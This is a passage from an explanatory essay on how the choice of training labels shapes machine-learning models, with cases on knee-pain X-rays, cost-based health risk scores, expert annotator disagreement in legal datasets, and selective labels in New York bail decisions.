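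where "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The size of $\beta$ is the gap that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad. If the measure of severity captures the damage that causes more pain among Black patients, $\beta$ shrinks. The table shows the gaps in points, with the reduction in brackets.

| Groups compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for radiologists' grade | Adjusted for the network's prediction |
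|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9%) | 6.1 (43%) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The network's prediction accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade. The X-rays showed something related to Black patients' pain that the standard grade had missed. The network's finer scale does not explain its advantage, because it still did better after the team sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades. It also predicted pain better than the grade within racial groups, so its advantage did not come only from detecting a patient's race in the image.

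The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label, because a new label can reveal only patterns that occur among the people in the dataset. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Networks trained on diverse samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

Doctors are more likely to offer knee replacement when the X-ray looks severe. In this dataset, Black patients had lower odds of having had knee surgery than other patients and about twice the odds of taking opioids. The team simulated a rule under which doctors consider a knee for replacement if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe disease. Of Black patients' knees, 11% qualified when severity was based on the radiologists' grade and 22% when it was based on the network's prediction, with the same total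 number of knees classed as severe.

### What the pain label leaves open

The network predicted pain poorly for individuals. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. That is enough to study differences between large groups, but two people with the same prediction could have very different amounts of pain.

More than half of the racial gap also remained. UNC School of Medicine quotes a report on the study which argues that closing the gap will also require attention to psychological and social factors, including stress caused by racism. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), who trained networks on the same X-ray collection to predict pain and other symptoms, also say that knee pain has causes both inside and outside the joint. Cutler, Meara and Stewart (2020), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain*, note that reports of pain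 also differ markedly across socioeconomic groups and are associated with physical limitations and disability insurance claims. This suggests that the reports contain real information about people's lives, whatever causes the pain.

The strength of the design is that a network given only an X-ray cannot detect stress directly. But a visible feature can predict pain without causing it. Suppose heavy manual work causes knee wear that shows on an X-ray and also strains the surrounding muscles, and only the muscles hurt. The network would correctly learn that this wear predicts pain, but replacing the joint would not relieve the pain. Pierson and colleagues checked for some such shortcuts, including body weight and differences between hospitals, and found no evidence that these explained the results. They could not determine which features the network used.

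Follow-up data also support the pain label. Among people with equal pain at the start, those for whom the network predicted more pain were more likely to have severe pain later, and their Kellgren–Lawrence grades tended to get worse. So the network had picked up more than how someone happened to fill in a questionnaire on one day. But a surgeon needs to know how much pain an operation would remove, which the network did not predict. Pierson and colleagues call their analysis of access to surgery speculative, and they had no data on whether the additional patients would have benefited.

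### Health costs as a label

A label taken from a factual record can also be badly wrong for its purpose. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many use software to predict who needs the help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

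The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, it automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The software treated Black and White patients about equally when measured against its own label, cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. It did not treat them equally when measured against health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes,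 higher blood pressure and worse kidney function.

The discrepancy arose because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including transport, competing demands from work, distrust of doctors and discrimination. A model that predicts costs accurately will learn this difference and give Black patients lower scores than their health warrants.

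The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model put in its top 3%.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
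| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The paper's better-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a simulation with the original software. The team replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody can know in advance, it shows the size of the disparity, not what a new label would achieve.

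Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The company that made the software repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company kept the model's inputs and training method but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted costs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

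### Outcomes are proxies too

The cost study counts against always replacing experts' opinions with outcomes, which the knee study alone might suggest developers should do. Next year's medical bill is an outcome, carefully recorded and free of experts' doubtful judgement. It was still a poor label because it measured the care people received, while the programme was for people who needed care.

The number of chronic conditions is a better label for that purpose, but a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. The count, like cost, will therefore be too low for patients who find it hard to see a doctor. Suppose two groups each have an average of five chronic conditions, and doctors have diagnosed 90% of them in one group and 75% in the other. The records show 4.5 and 3.75 conditions, so a model trained on them would still underrate the second group. Laboratory results help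 to check for this, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

The programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and even a perfect measure of illness would not quite identify them. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals assume these are the sickest patients. But someone with many well-managed conditions may gain less from an extra nurse than someone with one condition that is out of control. As with the knee operation, the ideal label would be the difference that help makes to each patient. No patient's record contains that difference, because each patient either gets the help or does not, and the same problem arises with bail decisions.

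Missing follow-up can also mislead. Lebovitz and colleagues give the example of a patient who never returns to the clinic. The diagnosis may have been right and the treatment successful, the patient may have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or the patient may have got worse and gone to another doctor. A dataset that records no return as a good outcome would group all three cases together. Treatment also hides outcomes. For example, surgeons remove early melanomas, so nobody sees how they would have developed untreated.

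Waiting for outcomes also has drawbacks. One Urbanside manager objected to the breast tools' pilots because it takes at least a year to discover that a "negative" result was wrong. A developer who waits five years may end up with excellent labels for scans from machines that have since become obsolete. Experts' readings will therefore remain useful, especially for findings, such as fractures, that another scan can soon confirm.

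In each successful label change, someone compared the old label with a measurement made in a different way. Pierson and colleagues compared grades with pain, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with diagnoses and blood tests. Neither new measurement was the target itself, but each was close enough to it, and independent enough of the old label, to reveal an error that measuring agreement with the old label could not have shown.

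### Peak ground truth

If a label differs from its target, a model can match the label too closely. In *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) define peak ground truth, named by analogy with peak oil, as the point beyond which a closer match with the reference labels no longer improves real-world performance. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe performance as falling after that point. Performance can either stop improving or fall, depending on the errors in the labels.

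Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases with yes-or-no labels, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Sixty of these errors come from a habit the experts share, such as calling a certain harmless shadow a nodule. The other 40 are random. The table shows a model at three stages of development.

| Stage | Matches the labels | Right about the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early: 100 errors of its own, all on correctly labelled cases | 80% | 90% |
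| Middle: right about every patient | 90% | 100% |
| Late: has also learned the experts' habit | 96% | 94% |

Both figures rise by ten points between the early and middle stages. By the late stage, the score has risen by six more points, but the model has become worse for patients. A developer who saw only the left-hand column would choose the late version. In this example, peak ground truth is a score of 90%.

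This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training cases and then does badly on new ones. The late model does very well on new cases, as long as the same experts label them. Random slips can also inflate a score if developers try many versions on one test set and keep the winner. If 20 models would each match 90% of labels in the long run, and their errors are independent, the best will typically score almost 92% on a test of 1,000 cases by luck.

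Kofler and colleagues propose a way to estimate the peak when the truth is unavailable. Agreement between experts gives a lower limit, and each expert's agreement with their own earlier readings gives an upper limit. The peak probably lies between the two. For the pathologists who sorted skin biopsies into five classes, that range would be 55% to 67% agreement. They argue that a model that scores above the upper limit has begun to fit noise in the labels.

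That last inference is too strong, because a model can match an expert's labels more often than the expert reproduces them just by being more consistent. A score above the upper limit is a reason to investigate, but consistency alone may explain it.

Shared habits cause the opposite problem, as Kofler and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented test set, suppose every expert has the same habit and makes random slips on about 4% of cases. Two experts would then agree on

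$$0.96^2 + 0.04^2 \approx 92\%$$

of cases, and so would two readings by the same expert. The method would put the peak at 92%, when the model was in fact at its best with a score of 90%. If the habit affected more cases, the estimate would stay at 92% while the true peak moved further down.

A more direct way to find the peak is to keep a second, smaller set of cases with a better measurement, such as a CT scan, a biopsy or a year of follow-up. Developers would save versions of the model during training and score each on both sets. If the score against the experts' labels keeps rising after the score on the better measurement has levelled off or begun to fall, the model has passed the peak. The second set has to be reasonably large, because with 200 cases a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which could hide a modest decline. Kofler and colleagues agree that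 locating the peak exactly would take an accurate measure of real-world performance and many experiments.

The three health-cost models show the same divergence, although they are separate models rather than stages of one. The model trained on total costs was the best at finding expensive patients and the worst at finding patients with many chronic conditions. Improving its cost predictions could easily have made it even worse at finding the second group.

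Kofler and colleagues also suggest asking experts to rate a model's output directly instead of comparing it with a stored answer. This would probably have exposed the brain tumour tool that outlined the scalp. It would help less with a bad habit the experts share, because they would approve of errors they make themselves.

### Judging a tool by what happens to patients

The choice of what to score matters even when most individual labels are right. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses programs that identify plasma cells, a type of immune cell, in bone marrow samples. The percentage of cells that are plasma cells is an important criterion for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with a threshold of 10%. Experts disagree about borderline cells.

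Suppose a sample has 200 cells, of which 19 are clearly abnormal plasma cells and three are borderline. An expert who rejects the borderline cells gets an abnormal share of 9.5%, while a program that accepts them gets 11%. They agree on 98.5% of the cells, but their results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The program's per-cell score would be excellent, but a per-patient score would show a disagreement that could affect whether someone starts chemotherapy.

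Gitau argues that a high score shows that a tool agrees with a particular consensus on a particular sample, but doesn't establish that the tool is clinically safe. The essay contains no new patient data. Gitau calls for studies of tools in use and monitoring after their release, and observes that published performance studies rarely describe either in adequate detail.

Some recent models do use outcomes. Researchers scored MelanoMAP, the 2025 model that predicts whether melanoma will return, on relapses instead of pathologists' opinions. This tests whether its warnings are accurate, but not whether patients live longer because their doctors have seen them. That depends on what the doctors do next. An accurate warning doesn't help a patient if it leads to the treatment they would have had anyway, or to one that doesn't work.

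For the knee model, a trial could answer that question more directly. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to use either the radiologists' grade or the network's prediction when considering patients for surgery, then compare everyone's pain and mobility a year or two later. The comparison would have to include patients who did not have surgery, because the two rules would select different people. Reported pain would still be a proxy, and patients who know that a new computer program chose them might feel more hopeful and report less of it. Measuring how far patients can walk would partly check for this.

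## Judges' votes and lawyers' annotations as labels

The studies of knee pain and health costs exposed a weak label by comparing it with a different measurement of the same patients. It is harder to say what the equivalent measurement would be for court rulings, because a majority vote of judges settles the case in law, whereas a majority vote of radiologists is evidence about a lung. If four of seven judges find that a state violated a prisoner's rights, then legally it did, even though the other three disagreed.

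Datasets of court cases store the outcome as a label such as "violation". How good that label is depends on whether the target is the court's ruling, the ruling the law required, or a just ruling.

### What a split vote means

If users want to know what the court decided, the label records the target itself, provided the dataset's makers copied it correctly. Dissenting votes don't make the label less accurate, but they matter to someone forecasting a similar case, because other judges may hear it. If 60% of a court's judges would find a violation and judges vote independently, a randomly chosen bench of seven would find one 71% of the time. The other 29% of benches would reach the opposite, equally binding ruling.

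If the target is the ruling that the law required, the judges' votes are again evidence of it, as doctors' labels are evidence of disease in a lung. Some judges on a divided bench have misread the law, and they may be the majority. Law has no equivalent of a scan or biopsy to show which judges were wrong. An appeal court can overturn the ruling, but its decision is also made by judges voting.

Using judges' votes as labels for the right answer assumes that the law contains one. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of uncertainty. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but perhaps not a bicycle. If a case falls in the penumbra, judges on both sides may have read the law competently, and adding more judges would not uncover an answer that the law doesn't contain.

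If the target is justice, even a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the result is just, because judges may correctly apply an unjust law. A judge can also vote for a result because the law requires it, even if they consider it unjust.

Rulings also affect later cases because judges are expected to follow earlier judgments, whereas a radiologist's reading doesn't change the next patient's lungs. Suppose a court rules by nine votes to eight that a police practice is lawful, and for the next ten years its judges unanimously reject complaints about the practice. Those unanimous votes are not independent evidence that the nine were right, because the later judges may just be following the earlier ruling.

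### From "do justice" to a list of features

Hildebrandt moves from the goal "do justice" to the requirement that like cases be treated alike, and then to the specification "select relevant features". A court that rejected every prisoner's complaint would treat like cases alike without doing justice.

The requirement also doesn't specify which cases are alike. Suppose two prisoners complain about identical cells, and one of them uses a wheelchair. The cases are alike only if disability is legally irrelevant, and judges may disagree about that. A developer who leaves disability out of the data has decided that question before training the model on any rulings. Hildebrandt warns that law is "not a bag of data", because unwritten law and fundamental rights affect how a court interprets the facts of a case.

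### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that one of its 46 member states has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Three judges decide cases covered by well-established case law, a Chamber of seven hears most others, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears some cases on referral. The judgment gives the outcome and the vote for each article of the Convention at issue. Datasets have usually kept only the outcome, so a finding of "no violation" by nine votes to eight looks the same as a unanimous one.

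In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) added the judges' votes back to the data. Their dataset, SV-ECHR, covers about 11,000 cases and ten articles, with 17,604 pairs of a case and an article that the applicant claimed the state had violated. They also found inconsistent outcomes for about 2% of the pairs in the existing training data, so even a label that only has to record a ruling can be wrong.

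The judges split on only about 7% of the pairs. In about 60% of the split Chamber votes, a single judge dissented. These figures may understate disagreement, because judges deliberate before they vote, and a judge with doubts may still join the majority. The three-judge committees can rule only if they are unanimous.

A lone dissent is hard to interpret. The bench normally includes a judge from the accused country, and earlier research found that these judges dissent more often than others when the court finds a violation. So a 6–1 vote may reflect a close legal question or one judge's connection to the country.

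Xu and colleagues worked with a legal expert to list reasons judges disagree. The Convention's wording is deliberately flexible, so several interpretations may be defensible. The facts may be long and confusing, and the case may involve a politically sensitive question with no clear precedent. Judges also differ in values and legal training, and both the law and individual judges' views change over time.

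Xu and colleagues then tested whether features of a case went with more divided votes. They measured division by entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for a 6–1 vote and 0.68 for a 4–3 vote. Votes were more divided when the accused state was in a group that they treated as having a high democratic reputation (an average of 0.51, against 0.48 for other states), but the difference, though statistically significant, is tiny. In cases about torture and ill-treatment, votes were more divided when the applicant was vulnerable, for example because of migration or discrimination (0.62 against 0.50). They call this result significant, but the test statistic they report, −1.89, would normally give a p-value of about 0.06, not the published 0.006.

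Their other two predictions failed. The Grand Chamber was no more divided than the smaller Chambers, and votes were slightly less divided in "key cases", which the court selects for their importance after the ruling. The experts suggested that the court may prefer cases on which its judges agreed.

### Matching the votes or forecasting the ruling

A lawyer could use a model's probabilities to identify cases that are likely to divide the judges. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict rulings from the facts of a case and the articles in dispute. The table gives results for 1,463 unanimous and 112 split votes. The "gap" is the average difference between the model's probability of a violation and the share of judges who voted for one.

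| Version of the model | F1, unanimous | F1, split | Gap, unanimous | Gap, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rulings | 69 | 54 | 25 points | 41 points |
| Same model with its confidence reduced | 69 | 54 | 37 points | 28 points |
| Trained on vote shares | 67 | 46 | 25 points | 41 points |

The model did worse on cases that split the judges, but its difficulty with a split case had almost no correlation with how evenly the judges had divided. Its probabilities were also far from the judges' vote shares. Always answering "50%" would never be off by more than 36 percentage points on a split vote of seven judges, while the model was off by an average of 41.

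Reducing the model's confidence everywhere brought it closer to divided benches but further from unanimous ones. Training on vote shares, as earlier teams did with the skin photographs, barely changed the gap. One likely reason is that only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs had a split vote. For the rest, the vote share and the ruling give the same label, and a 6–1 vote only lowers the label from 100% to 86%.

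Whether a model's confidence should match the votes is also debatable. Suppose a court finds a violation in 100 similar cases, each time by six votes to one. A model that gives each case an 86% chance of a violation matches the vote share, but it is underconfident about the ruling, since the court found a violation every time. A lawyer advising a client on the likely result would want a forecast close to 100%. The vote share would be more useful to someone deciding whether a legal question is still open.

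### Facts that the court wrote

These models predict a ruling from text that is also part of the judgment. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found only 12 that used suitable data. Most used the "facts" section of the published judgment, which doesn't exist until the court has decided. Each side usually gives a different account, and the court decides which facts to accept and which are relevant, so the section may contain clues to the outcome.

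Medvedeva and McBride cite an experiment on European Court cases. The best model had an F1 of 0.92 when it used facts from final judgments, but only 0.64 when it used the summaries the court publishes soon after receiving a complaint. A high score on facts from final judgments is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would forecast a pending case.

People can find it hard to work out a case's outcome even from the court's own version of the facts. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (2023), Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon asked 41 final-year students to read the facts of cases about the right to a fair trial and say whether the court had found a violation. They were right 51% of the time, while always answering "violation" would have scored 60%. Students who had studied the Convention or worked on its fair-trial cases scored 48%, other law students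 53%, and computer science students 49%.

Experienced human rights lawyers might do much better, partly because they know the precedents. But the result counts against the idea that the facts section alone determines the ruling in a way any trained reader can see. Models can still score well on such text by using legally irrelevant patterns, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that found models rely heavily on them.

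### Two lawyers mark the relevant facts

Even if a model predicts the right outcome, a lawyer will want to know which facts it relied on. To test whether it relied on the relevant facts, researchers need labels marking those facts, which court judgments don't supply in a convenient form. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two experts in human rights law to create these labels. For each article at issue, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that made a finding of violation or no violation more likely.

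The test set had 40 cases and 76 case-article pairs. Word-level kappa between the two experts averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. The average case was 2,764 words long, and one expert highlighted an average of 485 words per pair while the other highlighted 373. For a case and highlights of those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that the experts had only about 150 highlighted words in common.

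Some of this disagreement is about where a relevant passage starts and ends, which matters less than whether the passage is relevant. But Xu and colleagues attribute most of it to missing legal context. The experts did not know which complaint was the main one, and the task treated each article as a single unit. For example, Article 6, on fair trials, has several parts, and a delay that matters under one may be irrelevant under another. Better instructions could therefore raise agreement.

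The models' choices of important words also matched the experts' choices poorly. But the two experts differ so much that a poor match with one of them is weak evidence that a model has missed the relevant facts. Comparing the models' choices with the passages that both experts highlighted would be more informative.

### How legal datasets remove disagreement

*I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) reviewed datasets for legal machine learning and found that none retained any trace of disagreement between annotators. The accompanying publications often gave little information about how the final labels were chosen. Leaving out disagreement is odd in law, where courts exist partly to settle disputes about what a text means.

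Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, recorded what happened at each stage of annotation. They trained eight law students over more than ten rounds and gave them 200 provisions of EU law. The students marked features such as obligations, rights and "if–then" statements, with two or three students assigned to each feature. Each student was then told where there were disagreements, without seeing the others' labels, and could revise their own. Finally, one of the researchers acted as arbiter and corrected what he considered mistakes.

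The students also labelled 20 of the provisions a second time. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among three students, and kappa for each student's agreement with their own earlier labels.

| Feature | Agreement at first | After students' revisions | After the arbiter | Self-agreement of the three students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If–then statement | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.39, 0.51, −0.08 |
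| Obligation | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.39, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Prohibition | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | No examples in the repeated provisions |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.05, 0.00, not calculable |

The arbiter was supposed to remove mistakes and leave genuine disagreements. Agreement rose so much that van Dijck and colleagues suspect he often replaced reasonable readings with his own. For example, a provision that Member States "shall establish a legal and administrative framework" can be read as imposing an obligation or as granting a power. Users who saw only the final labels, with an alpha of 0.98 for prohibitions, could mistake one person's interpretation for a consensus.

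One student's two sets of "if–then" labels agreed no better than chance, although the first set had agreed well with both colleagues' labels. Van Dijck and colleagues infer that the student understood the task and took it seriously, and that more than one answer was justified. That is plausible, because long legal sentences can be divided into conditions and consequences in several ways. But the good agreement shows only that the student was careful in the first round, and attention may have slipped by the second, which came after 30 to 50 hours of labelling.

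The figures for rights suggest that each student had a stable idea of what a right is, but that these ideas differed between students. This evidence is weak, however, because each student marked only one to three rights in the 20 repeated provisions.

### A third lawyer's decision in France

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues asked whether passages from French court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. A keyword search would miss passages that did. They used OpenAI's o3 to find likely examples and selected 1,015 pairs of a passage and an article. Two legally trained annotators labelled every pair, and a third decided the 339 on which they disagreed. Agreement between the first two, measured by kappa, was 0.33.

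| First two lawyers | Pairs | Final label "yes" | Final label "no" | False positives by the best combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 676 | 425 | 251 | 21 |
| Disagreed | 339 | 25 | 314 | 45 |

The first lawyer answered "yes" for 50% of the pairs and the second for 67%. Where they disagreed, the third chose "no" 93% of the time. For 990 of the 1,015 pairs, the final label is therefore the same as if "yes" had required both of the first two lawyers to agree on it. If the third lawyer had always sided with the second, 249 labels, about a quarter of the dataset, would have been different.

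In one disputed passage, a court held that a copy of a credit agreement was only a "beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361 of the Civil Code. The second lawyer thought the court was applying that article. The first disagreed because consumer credit has its own rules of proof in a separate code, and the third sided with the first. The model answered "yes" with 87% confidence, which counts as an error even though the second lawyer gave the same answer.

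Floro and colleagues connect such cases with Hart's penumbra. The third lawyer judged that 43% of the disputed pairs involved passages that only described facts or a party's claims. In a borderline case, a court may apply a rule by discussing the facts in detail, so the passage can look like a description of events. Unlike a dispute about justice, this one is about a fact, whether the court relied on the article. The judge who wrote the passage might be able to say, but the annotators had only the text.

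The best combined model had an F1 of 0.70. Among pairs with the final label "no", it wrongly answered "yes" for 14.3% of the disputed ones and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. Seven of the nine individual models also had significantly higher false positive rates on disputed pairs. Two-thirds of the combined model's false positives were on disputed pairs, but these made up 56% of all pairs labelled "no", so the error rates are the better comparison.

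The paper's title overstates these results. The model's F1 and accuracy imply that it missed about 170 of the 450 pairs labelled "yes", and the first two lawyers had agreed on 425 of the 450. So the model must have been wrong on at least 24% of all the undisputed pairs and at most 21% of the disputed ones. Disagreement between lawyers helped predict the model's false alarms, but not where it would make the most errors overall.

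Its confidence still matched its accuracy less closely on disputed pairs, with an average gap of 0.30, compared with 0.15 elsewhere. Floro and colleagues suggest using such models to rank passages for a lawyer to read. When they combined several models without training them on the labels, 76% of the top 200 passages were labeled "yes".

### Asking about a fact or about a rule

Labels for legal decisions also depend on what annotators are asked. A company looking for rule-breaking posts might ask people whether each post contains dehumanising language, then have a program mark every "yes" as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether a post breaks the rule.

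The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each set of rules, they collected 2,000 photographs or short texts. Twenty people labelled each item under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If they marked any of the three, the researchers counted a violation. In the normative condition, people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

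People were less likely to find a violation when asked about the rule than in the descriptive condition. The share of violation labels was 15 to 20 percentage points lower on average for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The average absolute difference per item was about 20 points for meals and dogs and about 10 for clothing and comments.

A gap of this size matters most for borderline meals. Suppose 58% of people in the descriptive condition say that a meal has a prohibited feature, but only 40% in the other condition say that it breaks the policy. A majority vote would then label the meal a violation only in the descriptive condition, whereas a meal that nearly everyone considers acceptable would get the same label in both. The two conditions gave significantly different labels for 38% of all meals, but for 63% of the meals on which people in the descriptive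 condition disagreed most.

Missing context doesn't account for the whole gap between the descriptive and normative labels. People in the descriptive condition may have answered differently because they didn't know what the question was for. What counts as "high skin exposure", for example, may depend on whether someone is going to an office or a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group about the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. This group's labels also differed significantly from the normative ones in all four settings.

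The if–then rule could explain some of the difference, because one mistaken "yes" out of three is enough to trigger it, just as any one radiologist could label an X-ray abnormal. But people also marked 11 of the 12 features less often in the normative condition. In that condition, though, they chose the features after giving their verdict and may have selected fewer to stay consistent with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels found more violations than people did when they judged the rule directly. Training on descriptive labels reduced performance by an amount comparable to or greater than the effect of other choices developers often worry about, such as dataset size. Adding descriptive labels would not solve the problem, because they would have the same tendency to overstate violations.

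The study treats the normative labels as correct because it aims to reproduce human judgements about violations. Those judgements are not always the right target, because people who see the rule may excuse a minor breach that the people who wrote it meant to prohibit. The managers of a building that bans large dogs for safety reasons may want strict enforcement and could then prefer the descriptive labels, but they would be choosing a stricter rule than most people apply.

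## Bail decisions whose outcomes are only partly seen

A bail judge has to forecast what a person will do, unlike a court ruling on a human rights complaint, which decides what a state has already done. Bail is release before trial on a promise to return to court, sometimes with a payment as well. More than two-thirds of people in United States jails are awaiting trial, and the law presumes them innocent.

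A developer building a model to advise bail judges can choose between two labels. One is the judge's decision to release or detain. Every case has one, but a model trained on it learns to predict judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. If a strict judge detains 60% of people with a certain record, a lenient judge detains 20%, and each hears half the cases, the model will predict a 40% chance of detention for such people. A third judge could learn from that figure what colleagues do, but not how often these people miss court. The model also reproduces any mistakes that judges share, as models trained on doctors' labels do.

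The other label is whether the defendant later came to court. This is closer to the target, at least in New York City, where judges base release on whether they expect the defendant to appear (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). But a detained defendant almost always appears because the jail brings them, so the label doesn't show whether they would have come if released. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave the name "selective labels problem" to situations like this, where an earlier decision determines which cases have an informative outcome.

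### From 12% to 52%

Suppose a court releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 60 miss court. The records don't show whether the 40 detained defendants would have appeared if released. If the judge had released everyone, the share who missed court could therefore have been anywhere from 12%, if all 40 had appeared, to 52%, if none had.

The width of this range is the share of defendants who were detained, here 40 percentage points, so more cases from the same judges would not narrow it. The rate among released defendants, 12 of 60 or 20%, equals the true rate for all defendants only if the detained would have missed court equally often. Judges try to detain the people most likely to miss court, so the true rate is probably higher, but we can't tell from the records how much higher.

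### Strict and lenient judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to learn about some of the detained defendants, whose outcomes could not be observed. Their data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released almost three-quarters of them. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict missed court dates from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

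The court's timetable largely determines which judge hears a case, so judges in the same courthouse at similar times see similar defendants. Some judges release many more defendants than others. Whether a borderline defendant is jailed or released can therefore depend on the timetable, which works much like random assignment in an experiment.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss court. To test a model, the researchers have it pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention.

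| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then the model detains 20 more | 70 | 9 |

At the same release rate, the model would have had 9 missed court dates, compared with 12 for the strict judge. The release rates have to match because jailing more people can reduce missed dates under any decision rule. The lenient judge had released all 90 people, so each person's outcome was on record.

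The lenient judge's records also narrow the range of possible rates. Based on the strict judge's cases alone, the rate if everyone were released could be anywhere from 12% to 42%, while the lenient judge's cases limit it to between 18% and 28%. Because the two judges saw similar people, the narrower range applies to both groups.

The test depends on several assumptions. The judges must have had similar defendants, which researchers can check for recorded traits such as age and charge but not for unrecorded ones. The lenient judge must not be unusually good at choosing whom to detain, because the model's result includes those 10 detentions. Defendants must also behave the same way whichever judge releases them. They might not if the strict judge sets higher bail, since a defendant who wants the money back has a stronger reason to return. Even if these assumptions hold, the test provides no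 information about the 10 people the lenient judge detained.

The study's best-known figures come from a policy simulation. If courts followed the model's ranking, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The paper uses "crime" to mean the predicted outcome, which in the main analysis is a missed court date. To follow the ranking at the same jailing rate, courts would have to release some people whom judges detained, and the simulation estimates their behaviour from similar people who were released. These gains therefore depend on a stronger assumption than the comparison between strict and lenient judges does.

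### Aims the label leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may care about other things besides the outcome the model predicts, such as violent crime or racial inequity. For example, two defendants might each have a 20% chance of missing court, but one is accused of shoplifting and the other of threatening a former partner. A judge who detains only the second looks inconsistent if the label is missed court dates, but may sensibly be trying to prevent violence.

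The team checked some of these aims. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and courts could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence that the model didn't just reduce missed court dates while letting violent crime rise. The team couldn't check aims that nobody recorded, such as sparing a defendant who would lose a job or leave a child without a carer.

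In later research, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this figure is a minimum, some of the remaining judges may make such mistakes too.

### Settlements and appeals

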